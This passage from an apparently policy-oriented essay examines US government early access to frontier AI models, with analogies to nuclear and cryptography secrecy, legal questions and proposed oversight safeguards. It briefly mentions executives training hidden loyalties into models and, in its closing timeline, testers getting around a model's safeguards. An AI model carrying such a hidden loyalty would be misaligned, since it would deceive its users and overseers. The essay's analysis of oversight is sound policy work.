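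### The president, Congress and the courts

In 2026, secrecy probably gave the US executive branch more of an advantage over Congress than early access did. Congress and the courts can use nearly all the same models a few weeks after officials first test them. But Congress had not seen the testing framework's rules by September, and its members cannot ask what an agency is doing with a model they do not know exists.

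Control over releases could also let the executive influence what AI models tell their users. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. It points to President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". A company that wanted a quick release might agree, and users couldn't tell why the model's answers had changed. The Center gives no example of such a demand and says only that one is easy to imagine.

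Courts can still check officials in public disputes, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon. But if an agency used a secret model to search a private citizen's messages, that person might never know there was anything to challenge.

### The ruling party and the opposition

The Center for American Progress also imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic one. The party with the best new model could write better advertisements, study voters more closely and find weaknesses in its opponent's computers.

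With a lead of about 30 days, most of these advantages would be small, because the other party could use public models that were only slightly worse. Hacking is an exception. One break-in during the last month of a campaign could be enough to steal a candidate's private emails, and the election would be over before the other party could use the same model to fix its systems.

No public evidence shows that either political party received a model early. But the government was approving trusted partners in the months before November's congressional elections, and it has withheld their names. It could still show the list to the opposition's leaders in Congress, who could at least confirm that it included no political organisation.

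A president would also have financial reasons to misuse the system. The Center suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. This example is also hypothetical, but the same secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect.

### The United States and its allies

Privileged access has already excluded people outside the United States. Before June, Anthropic let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to check their systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Some ran hospitals, power networks and water supplies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered that every foreign national be barred from Anthropic's newest models. The order applied to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan despite their intelligence-sharing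 agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

The leaders of those countries met President Trump in France a few days later, at a summit of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had talked, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners might be countries or companies. The European Union was also seeking access to Mythos to study its effects.

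American organisations came first when the restrictions eased. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) and *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) both describe the recipients as American. The government lifted its remaining controls four days later, so the extra delay for foreigners was short. Even so, a hospital in Lyon had learned that a decision in Washington could take away a security tool overnight.

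The next dispute was about testing. In September the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. Stan (2026) quotes the explanation, "because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

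A government can reasonably want to test its own companies' models first, if only to limit leaks. But excluding the British institute meant losing a second opinion. It also meant losing much of what the public could learn from government tests, because the institute publishes more about its tests of American models than CAISI does.

The administration soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained access but could not stop Washington from withdrawing it again.

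Allies may respond by depending less on American companies. The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it in 1946, and a similar response could eventually leave the United States with less control over AI. In the meantime, allied governments that choose weaker European models would have worse tools than the US government.

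### What if only companies have the strongest models?

Keeping governments away from unreleased models would leave those models with a few unelected company executives. The whole coup argument could apply to these executives too. An executive could train a hidden loyalty into a model, keep the best version for the company and use it to manipulate politicians or outmanoeuvre regulators. Davidson and colleagues treat the heads of AI companies as possible coup leaders alongside heads of state.

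A government that could not examine the models would struggle to notice any of this. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind" about the models inside companies and how they were protected from theft. They wanted the government to require more information from developers and to test models earlier. Officials who know nothing about a model also have to believe what its developer tells them, which gives the developer more influence over policy.

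Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI. The essay shares Senator Bernie Sanders's concern but rejects his proposal for the public to own half the stock of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give the government votes in how they are run. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the government nationalised AI, companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians than into making better products.

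The case for some state access is very strong. Voters can remove a president, and courts and legislatures can limit what officials do, but the public has no comparable control over the chief executive of an AI company.

However, a government can inspect a model without being its only user or keeping the rules secret. A civilian agency could examine a model without giving it to the NSA, and could share its findings with Congress. State access also does little to limit a company's power if officials and the company both benefit from keeping others out. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the president does not restrain the company because the two have become partners.

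### One national project or several?

Some people would go further than early access and combine American or Western AI development in one project, usually under close government control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with letting several companies compete and concludes that it is "very unclear" which would be better.

A single project would not have to race other Western developers, so it might spend more time on safety. But regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies look for faults in each other's products. The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, but it might prompt China to start a similar project. American leaders who had justified the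 project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but foreign spies would try harder to get in. A very large project might employ so many people across so many buildings that it would be no easier to protect than several small ones.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Such a project would have no Western competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct and no pressure to sell its best models to the public. Hidden loyalties would be harder to find because fewer independent experts could look for them. The project would also work more closely with the president, since officials would not have to divide their attention among several companies.

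The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, or by limiting the project's lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would be enough, because a project with enormous power could ignore or change them, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good products to survive. It tentatively thinks one project would probably be worse than several.

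The United States still has several leading developers, so it is far from having a single project, but the government could move in that direction without buying the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. If officials decide when every leading developer may release a model and who gets it first, some of the benefits of having several independent developers can disappear even if the companies stay privately owned.

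### How big a gap would be dangerous?

The danger from exclusive access depends on how long a group keeps its lead and how quickly AI improves during that time. Delaney and Acharya cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, a group with a lead of m months would have models that could complete tasks 2^(m/7) times as long as everyone else's models could.

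AI might also speed up its own development. The last column shows what would happen if progress were ten times faster, so that task length doubled about every three weeks.

| Length of the lead | Advantage at the estimated pace | Advantage if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 20 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 380 times |

At the estimated pace of progress, a month's lead would hardly help anyone take over a country. Six months would be more useful, but opponents would still have AI that could do tasks more than half as long as those the leader's AI could do. If progress were much faster, a six-month lead could leave everyone else with AI that was useless by comparison. Hardware shortages and slow experiments might prevent progress that fast, and nobody knows how well task length measures the ability to win a political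 struggle.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which progress is so fast that the first group to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. It also describes the opposite case, in which development runs into obstacles, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. The table partly explains why such different outcomes are possible.

A lead is also useful only with enough computing power. An official with a stolen copy of a model and a few chips could run far fewer copies than a company with a large data centre. A government would therefore usually need a developer's cooperation to replace thousands of workers with AI, unless it had built or seized data centres.

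The American framework's 30-day review creates a shorter lead than the three to nine months Kokotajlo thinks companies already have, so it is a minor worry on its own if the public soon receives the model. Withholding a model from the public permanently is more worrying, because the lead would last until someone else built something similar. Open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year on hacking, but that comparison includes only closed models that outsiders could test.

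No public evidence shows that officials anywhere have used exclusive access to a frontier model to seize power, influence an election or spy on political opponents. In the clearest recent abuse that a court has found, officials punished Anthropic for its criticism by using contracts and legal labels rather than a better model. The NSA has reportedly targeted foreign networks and the government's own systems in its work with Mythos. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because officials have had such capable models for less than a year and the people most likely to know about any misuse are not free to talk about it.

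## Do the nuclear and cryptography comparisons hold for AI?

How long anyone can keep a lead in AI depends partly on whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or cryptography. Neither comparison fits AI as a whole. A model's weights, its training methods, its test results and the discoveries it produces all spread in different ways, so a lesson that suits one can be wrong for another.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI |
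|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the knowledge | Governments and their contractors | Universities, companies and intelligence agencies | Mostly private companies |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Copying the key object | Easy for drawings, impossible for bomb material | Easy | Easy for anyone with full access to the weights |
| Time others took to catch up | Four years (Soviet Union), seven years (Britain) | Two years to at least 16 | About half a year for open models on hacking |
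| Civilian use | Power and medicine, but not bomb designs | Almost everyone who goes online | Very wide |
| Does publication help defenders? | Rarely | Usually, if they can replace the weak method | It depends on the object |

AI is closer to cryptography than to nuclear weapons in who makes it and who uses it. A government that wants to withhold a frontier model has to restrain a business with customers, whereas the Manhattan Project was run by the government itself and had none. Withholding a model might also deprive hospitals, programmers and scientists of its help, while the public loses almost nothing when a bomb design is kept secret.

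### What scholars take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose copying a nuclear institution, which attracts heavy criticism. For example, many writers want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material. Critics reply that inspectors would struggle to monitor software, which changes quickly and is easy to hide.

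Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because people can also learn from policies that failed or would not transfer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other governments might take the same view of a plan to share the best AI models only with American-approved partners.

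The works that discuss secrecy are mostly sceptical of it. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy among physicists had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind. He therefore argues that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can make an organisation's own decisions worse and destroy the trust countries need to cooperate.

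The review cannot show how many scholars find the comparison useful, because Hatz left out works that discuss it without studying a nuclear case closely or recommending anything for AI. This probably excluded some scholars who dismiss the comparison. Countries have also had to learn to live with nuclear weapons for the first time only once, so nobody can be sure which results came from good policy and which from luck.

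### Weights and chips

Weights are the part of AI most like plutonium. They are expensive to make, and a rival cannot work them out from a published paper. As with plutonium, the best protection is for the developer to keep them in a few places and limit who can access them.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that weights can fill terabytes but are trivial to copy for someone with unthrottled access. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second, copying would take about 23 days, which would give guards much longer to notice. A company with millions of customers would need a faster connection than that, but it could still limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

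Stealing model weights can mean copying them and leaving the originals in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. A government can keep a bomb in storage for decades, but a company has to connect its model to the internet to sell it. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to do this and be certain that attackers cannot extract the weights. Hatz cites researchers who found no direct nuclear parallel for the risk from published weights.

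Chips are a better target for nuclear-style controls because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes many of them. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips also do less to stop someone who has stolen a finished model, because running one copy takes far less hardware than training it.

Before the Fable order, American export controls on AI mostly covered chips and computing hardware, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Biden administration had also planned to control the weights of the most powerful closed models under its "AI diffusion" rule. According to Just Security, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation".

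### Methods, test results and discoveries

Training methods are more like the physics of the 1930s. A researcher can explain a good idea in a few sentences and take it to a new employer, and a rival may think of it independently. The carbon measurement of 1940 suggests that secrecy can work for a specific result that few laboratories can obtain. But if leading developers had many such results and kept them secret, open models would probably be more than half a year behind.

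Strict secrecy would also exclude many of the researchers who produce new ideas. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and background checks on them could take years or fail. Nevo would apply the strictest protection only to the small groups that work directly with the weights of frontier models. Nuclear history supports this approach, since controls on nuclear material lasted longer than secrecy about basic bomb design.

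AI test results are more like records of nuclear fallout than like bomb designs. A chemical analysis of the fallout could have helped weapons designers, and a full account of how a model carried out an attack could help criminals. But a plain warning would mostly help the people at risk.

If a model discovers a weakness in an encryption method, the discovery resembles a cryptography paper. Anyone who understands the idea can use it, other researchers may be close to finding it, and people can protect themselves by switching to another method. Delaying publication can give them time to switch, but permanent secrecy leaves them relying on a method that a rival may already be able to break.

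The NSA's old review scheme would not work for everything AI models discover. Its reviewers had read about 46 papers by 1982, whereas Anthropic had listed nearly 38,000 possible software flaws by November 2026. Reviewers could study an important mathematical result carefully, but they would need general rules for most software flaws.

Nuclear history is a better guide when a model produces a weapon design, because defenders have no equivalent of a software patch against a bomb. American law may also already treat some of that information as secret.

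### Does the Atomic Energy Act cover a model's answers?

*AI "Born Secret"?*, an essay by Zhang and Henderson published by Princeton University, argues that Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act could include a bomb design that a model pieces together from public sources, because such data is secret however it is produced. The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so.

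Zhang and Henderson suggest that the law may apply differently to closed and open models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer that reveals a bomb design would be Restricted Data. Users of an open model can remove the filters. If they could then retrieve the design, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the design in them. A developer could then break the law by publishing the weights without knowing that they contained a secret.

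Prosecutors would still have to prove what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case largely inferred this from the danger of the information. They suggest that prosecutors could also cite a company's own warnings as evidence, such as Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that AI was getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. This would be perverse, because a company that looked for the danger and reported it would be easier to prosecute than one that never looked.

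Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even if the model used only public sources. That seems too confident, because they rely heavily on one judge's preliminary order in a case the government abandoned, and the magazine's editors in that case knew what they were about to print. Prosecutors would also face the same problem as officials in 1979, because charging a model's developer would suggest that the design it produced was accurate.

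The Act does give developers a good reason to involve the government early. A company without access to nuclear secrets cannot easily tell whether a model's bomb design would work, and it might spread Restricted Data by asking outside physicists. Zhang and Henderson want officials to set clear thresholds and explain how to test for them, because small developers lack the private contacts that large ones have.

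The nuclear cases also raise doubts about whether restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, as Morland later did for his article. Physicists with no weapons experience had already done so in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. If an AI model can do the same for anyone, governments may get more protection from guarding plutonium than from restricting what models can answer.

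The Act could also limit state regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain mass-casualty disasters involving nuclear and other weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson warn that federal law may prevent states from regulating the nuclear part of this risk.

### Is a model speech?

Laws that restrict other AI research or models would raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. People write, discuss and teach algorithms, as cryptographers did with Bernstein's encryption program. Weights are trillions of numbers that people don't read to learn each other's ideas, so they are more like object code, the version of a program meant for a machine, which the *Bernstein*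 ruling did not protect.

FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, takes a broader view in a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the brief, which compares a developer's choices about what a model will say or refuse to a newspaper's editorial choices. It cites a March 2026 case in which a California federal court applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by xAI, although a law can survive that scrutiny.

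The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, doubts that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers and asks who is speaking when a chatbot responds. Mark and Scher say it is the user. They think the law will protect people who express themselves through a model, as it protects people who use other tools, without giving the model any rights. On this view, users might be able to challenge a ban on a model even if its weights are not speech.

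Lawyers also disagree about how this affects export controls. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that such controls have always covered intangible software. A Harvard Law Review essay replies that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, partly to protect free access to information. Anthropic might struggle to use that exemption because it kept Fable's weights on its own servers.

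### Could the government classify AI research or require approval?

An order forbidding a researcher to publish would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, a test from the Pentagon Papers case. Even if officials labelled a paper secret, they would still have to justify enforcing that label against someone outside government.

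In 1979 officials could point to Hiroshima as evidence of the danger. Mark and Scher doubt that judges would accept a forecast about AI as readily. They wrote that in September 2025, and officials could now also cite the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos. But a paper about a training method is several steps away from an attack, so the government would find it hard to prove that publishing it would cause immediate harm.

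Their doubts carry some weight because they themselves favour classifying dangerous AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. But in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute's summary of the work, Mark (2025) calls it a starting point and says the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

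Mark and Scher think an Act of Congress requiring approval before a model's release would be easier to defend. Courts treat a licence to speak as a prior restraint too, but can allow it if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly and have to justify a refusal, and if applicants can go to court. These rules come partly from a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The government may not need all of these safeguards if it regulates how developers release models rather than what the models say.

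That distinction is hard to apply to safety tests because they cover both conduct, such as breaking into a network, and content, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon. If a court decided that a law restricted content, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet that standard. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

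Courts have also upheld many limits on what software does. In 2008 a federal judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

If the August framework were a compulsory licence for speech, it would be hard to defend, because most developers have never seen its standards. Making it voluntary may not solve the problem if officials threaten developers who refuse. FIRE cites a 1963 Supreme Court ruling against a Rhode Island commission that had pressured distributors to stop selling certain books. The commission had no power to ban the books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. A developer could compare that reminder with Kessler's remark in July about his bureau's "tools", but would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected speech.

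### What did the courts decide in 2026?

The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concerned Anthropic's public criticism of officials and did not depend on whether a model is speech. The government argued that the company's statements were unprotected because they were part of a contract negotiation, but Judge Lin held that a company can speak about a matter of public concern while negotiating.

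Parts of her reasoning could help a developer if officials blocked its model. She wrote that courts owe the government deference on national security but must still decide whether it has broken the Constitution. She also held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it, since nothing urgent prevented that. Officials with evidence of an imminent cyberattack would have a stronger case for acting before the developer could respond.

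In September, the appeals court in Washington took a different view of the officials' motives, so a developer could not count on other judges to follow Lin.

The June export order would have tested the government's power over releases more directly. But officials lifted its last restrictions a week after an Anthropic customer sued, which left the court little time to rule.

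## Which safeguards would keep the benefits and limit the harm?

Most proposed safeguards would let officials test a model early and hold it back in an emergency, but would limit how long they can take, what reasons they can give and how much they can keep secret. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that the Fable order made a federal law urgent, whether or not the order was wise. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

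### The bills, the leaked draft and the Accord

The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed private assessors. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in July, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as in committee in September.

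Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA could not block the release or make the developer fix anything, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains.

Senators from both parties also worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that their talks had stalled by 29 September. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but the Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI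 safety bill after Republican objection*.

In October Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes thresholds for harm close to those in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates criticised the draft and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

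Of these safeguards, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) is in effect. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, as signing it on 29 September. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

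All the commitments with deadlines apply to the companies, and none covers what officials do with early access. Intelligence and defence officials, as well as civilians, lead the task force that agreed the deadlines. Its chair is the Director of National Intelligence, and one vice chair is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

### Public thresholds and secret test questions

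Officials could publish the criteria for reviewing a model while keeping the test questions secret. Developers could then plan ahead, and officials would find it harder to single out one developer. The encryption export rules of the 1990s worked this way.

The FRONTIER Act would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, a figure that developers can estimate before they start. But De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough screen, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 calculations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

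De Mooy would add tests for dangerous abilities and for changes that developers make after the main training. Officials could still get around a clear threshold by adding a vague one, such as the "national security risks" in the August framework. A law could require officials to give written reasons whenever they review a model that the public threshold does not cover.

### Deadlines that end in release

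De Mooy's proposal would set a time limit for each review and let the developer release the model if officials had not acted by then. This would stop officials from punishing a company by stalling. Officials could approve the model, attach conditions, limit who gets it, set a fixed delay to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named law, and they would have to give written reasons for each decision.

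Agencies can get around a deadline by repeatedly renewing an order, as they have with patent secrecy orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary renew a 90-day order any number of times, though each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Officials could also claim that a developer's submission was incomplete, so that the time limit never began to run, or ask the developer to agree to an extension. A fixed list of required materials would prevent the first tactic, and publishing the number of extensions would discourage the second.

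Reporting flaws should have a deadline too, because early access leads to repairs only if officials report what they find. Officials could tell developers and software makers about flaws within days, unless the Vulnerabilities Equities Process approved a delay. The nondisclosure terms for early access would have to exempt flaws in other companies' products, so that the terms could not override that process.

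### Equal access for a defensive agency

In April 2026 the NSA had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not. Under a simple rule, a civilian defensive agency would get every model the NSA gets, on the same day and with the same safeguards removed. Congress separated nuclear safety from weapons work in 1974, partly because a single agency had done both badly.

A formal right to equal access would not be enough. In the late 1980s, NIST was legally responsible for civilian computer security but had so few specialists that it needed the NSA's help. Officials could similarly weaken CISA by denying it staff or computing power, or by classifying the results so highly that few of its employees could read them.

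Warner's bill would give the NSA a copy of the model's weights. The agency does not need the weights for most tests, and it could use them for years without the developer knowing how.

### Access for several bodies

If CAISI, CISA, the NSA and Britain's AI Security Institute all tested a model, one could catch what another missed or chose to ignore. If the developer and these four agencies each held a copy of the weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Most of that extra risk would disappear if the agencies instead tested a single copy on the developer's servers.

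Agencies that answer to the same president are not very independent of each other, so each would need the right to report separately. The NSA, for example, could delay NIST's encryption standards. A foreign institute is more independent, but in September the White House briefly tried to put itself ahead of Britain's institute.

State governments could also provide a check, but the FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. In return, state attorneys general could receive the assessors' reports and sue developers that broke the rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would help them monitor developers, but it wouldn't help them monitor federal agencies.

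### Outside reviewers who can publish a dissent

A few outside experts with security clearances could check the officials' tests without making the tests public. They would need a wide remit, because the experts who reviewed the Clipper chip's cipher published nothing about the flaw in the rest of the system. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions, including disagreements. Congress set a precedent in 1957, when it required the Atomic Energy Commission to publish its experts' reports on proposed reactors.

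The agency could undermine the panel by choosing agreeable members or by taking away a critic's clearance, as officials did to Oppenheimer. An outside body such as the National Academies could instead appoint the members for fixed terms. Officials could remove specified kinds of secrets from a dissent, but they would need a short deadline. Without one, they could hold the dissent back until after the model's release.

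Current proposals mostly call for outsiders to check developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have to publish the report within 30 days and explain any redactions. Assessors would have to be independent of the AI industry and could lose their licence if a model they had passed turned out to be dangerous.

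Anthropic's draft would only require evaluators to register. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator the next time, and the Accord's auditors could face the same pressure to be lenient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had proposed that an independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's own tests, which would at least let outsiders notice if the evaluator was lenient.

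### Published rules for choosing partners

Officials could publish the qualifications for trusted partners, such as responsibility for important software, adequate security and a promise to use the model only for defence. Rejected applicants would get written reasons and could apply again.

Without such rules, officials may help mainly the organisations they know, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it warned Kodak, but not families, about fallout. A hospital network without lobbyists could be similarly overlooked if officials choose partners mainly from the developers' customer lists.

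Published criteria can also favour insiders. A rule that every partner must have an expensive secure facility would exclude many of the people who maintain open-source software. Officials could still approve a favoured bank's application in a week and leave its rival waiting for months. As a check, they could publish waiting times and the number of applications and refusals for each industry without naming applicants, and let leaders of both parties in Congress see the names.

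### Logs that inspectors general can read

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside American agencies, could check who had used a model, what they had asked it and why. The August framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who has used a model, so agencies may already keep part of this record. With good logs, inspectors could catch an employee who searched a politician's messages, or a team that attacked a foreign network with a model provided for testing.

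An agency could give the inspector general a cryptographic hash of each day's log entries, much as Anthropic publishes hashes of unfixed software flaws. If the agency or anyone else later changed an entry, the log would no longer match its hash. But the log would not show what someone did with a separate copy of the weights, which is another reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers.

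Inspectors general are also vulnerable to pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. De Mooy proposes that an agency that misses a required report notify an inspector general or Congress, and that a log of any exceptions be published. Notifying both would make the missed report harder to hide.

### Reports to Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send any emergency order to four congressional committees within three days, along with the reasons for it. The Secretary would also report on the use of these powers at least twice a year. The reports would be unclassified as far as possible, with secret details in an annex.

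Using four committees should reduce the risk that one becomes too friendly with the agency it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. But the bill does not include the intelligence committees, whose members are the most likely to know what the NSA is doing. The required reports cover restrictions on developers, so they largely leave out the NSA's use of early access.

Officials can obey a reporting rule and still reveal little, as they did with their figures on software flaws. A law on AI reviews could therefore list the figures officials must report. De Mooy wants the public to be told each year how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

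The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override an order to restrict a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can undo such a decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. It would be easier to make long restrictions expire unless Congress voted to extend them.

### Court review of an order to hold back a model

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). That would protect companies from orders like the one against Fable, but *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

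The FRONTIER Act would let officials issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and can last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, see the evidence and make the Secretary justify the order, but the Secretary, or someone the Secretary chose, would decide the result. No court could review the order until the Secretary had made it final, except for constitutional challenges.

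The restrictions on Fable lasted less than three weeks. Under the bill, a similar order could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. The public might not hear of it either, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders and cancellations, but not provisional orders that expired. These rules would make it easier for officials to back down before a court could rule on their powers, as they did over *The Progressive* and Bernstein's encryption program.

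Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can approve spying on a suspected foreign agent in an emergency without a court order, but has to apply to a court within seven days. An AI law could make a similar compromise by letting the Secretary restrict a model at once and requiring a judge to examine the evidence a week later.

Court review is also of little use if officials can restrict a model without it. The bill would make its emergency orders the only legal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not issue another export order on those grounds. They could still cite a different risk or ask a company to delay "voluntarily", as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6. They would find this harder if every request for a delay had to be in writing and go to Congress.

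### From notice to release, day by day

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into a common type of water-plant controller with little human help, and plans to release it on day 31. The table combines the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders with the other safeguards.

| Day | What happens | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer sees that its model is above the public threshold and notifies the government. | The Commerce Department and congressional committees know about the model. The public sees only that a review has begun. |
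| 2 | CAISI, CISA and the NSA start testing one copy on the developer's servers. | Outside reviewers can see the tests, and inspectors general can read the logs. |
| 9 | The model finds an unknown flaw and breaks into a test controller. | The developer, the three agencies and the reviewers know. |
| 10 | CISA reports the flaw and tells water companies to disconnect their controllers from the internet. | The controller's maker knows about the flaw. The water companies know what to do. Neither knows which model found it. |
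| 15 | Partners that meet the published criteria get the model. | The partners know what it can do. The public knows how many there are. |
| 27 | Testers get around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix them. | The developer, the agencies and the reviewers know. |
| 30 | The fix fails, and the Secretary issues a provisional order. | The developer gets the reasons and the conditions for ending the order. The public learns that officials have delayed a model over a hacking risk. |
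| 33 | The Secretary sends Congress the order and the reasons. | The four committees know why officials acted. |
| 37 | A judge examines the evidence and lets the order stand. | The public learns the result. |
| 48 | Better safeguards pass the tests, and most water companies have installed a patch. The Secretary cancels the order. | The public can read the decision, with some details removed. |
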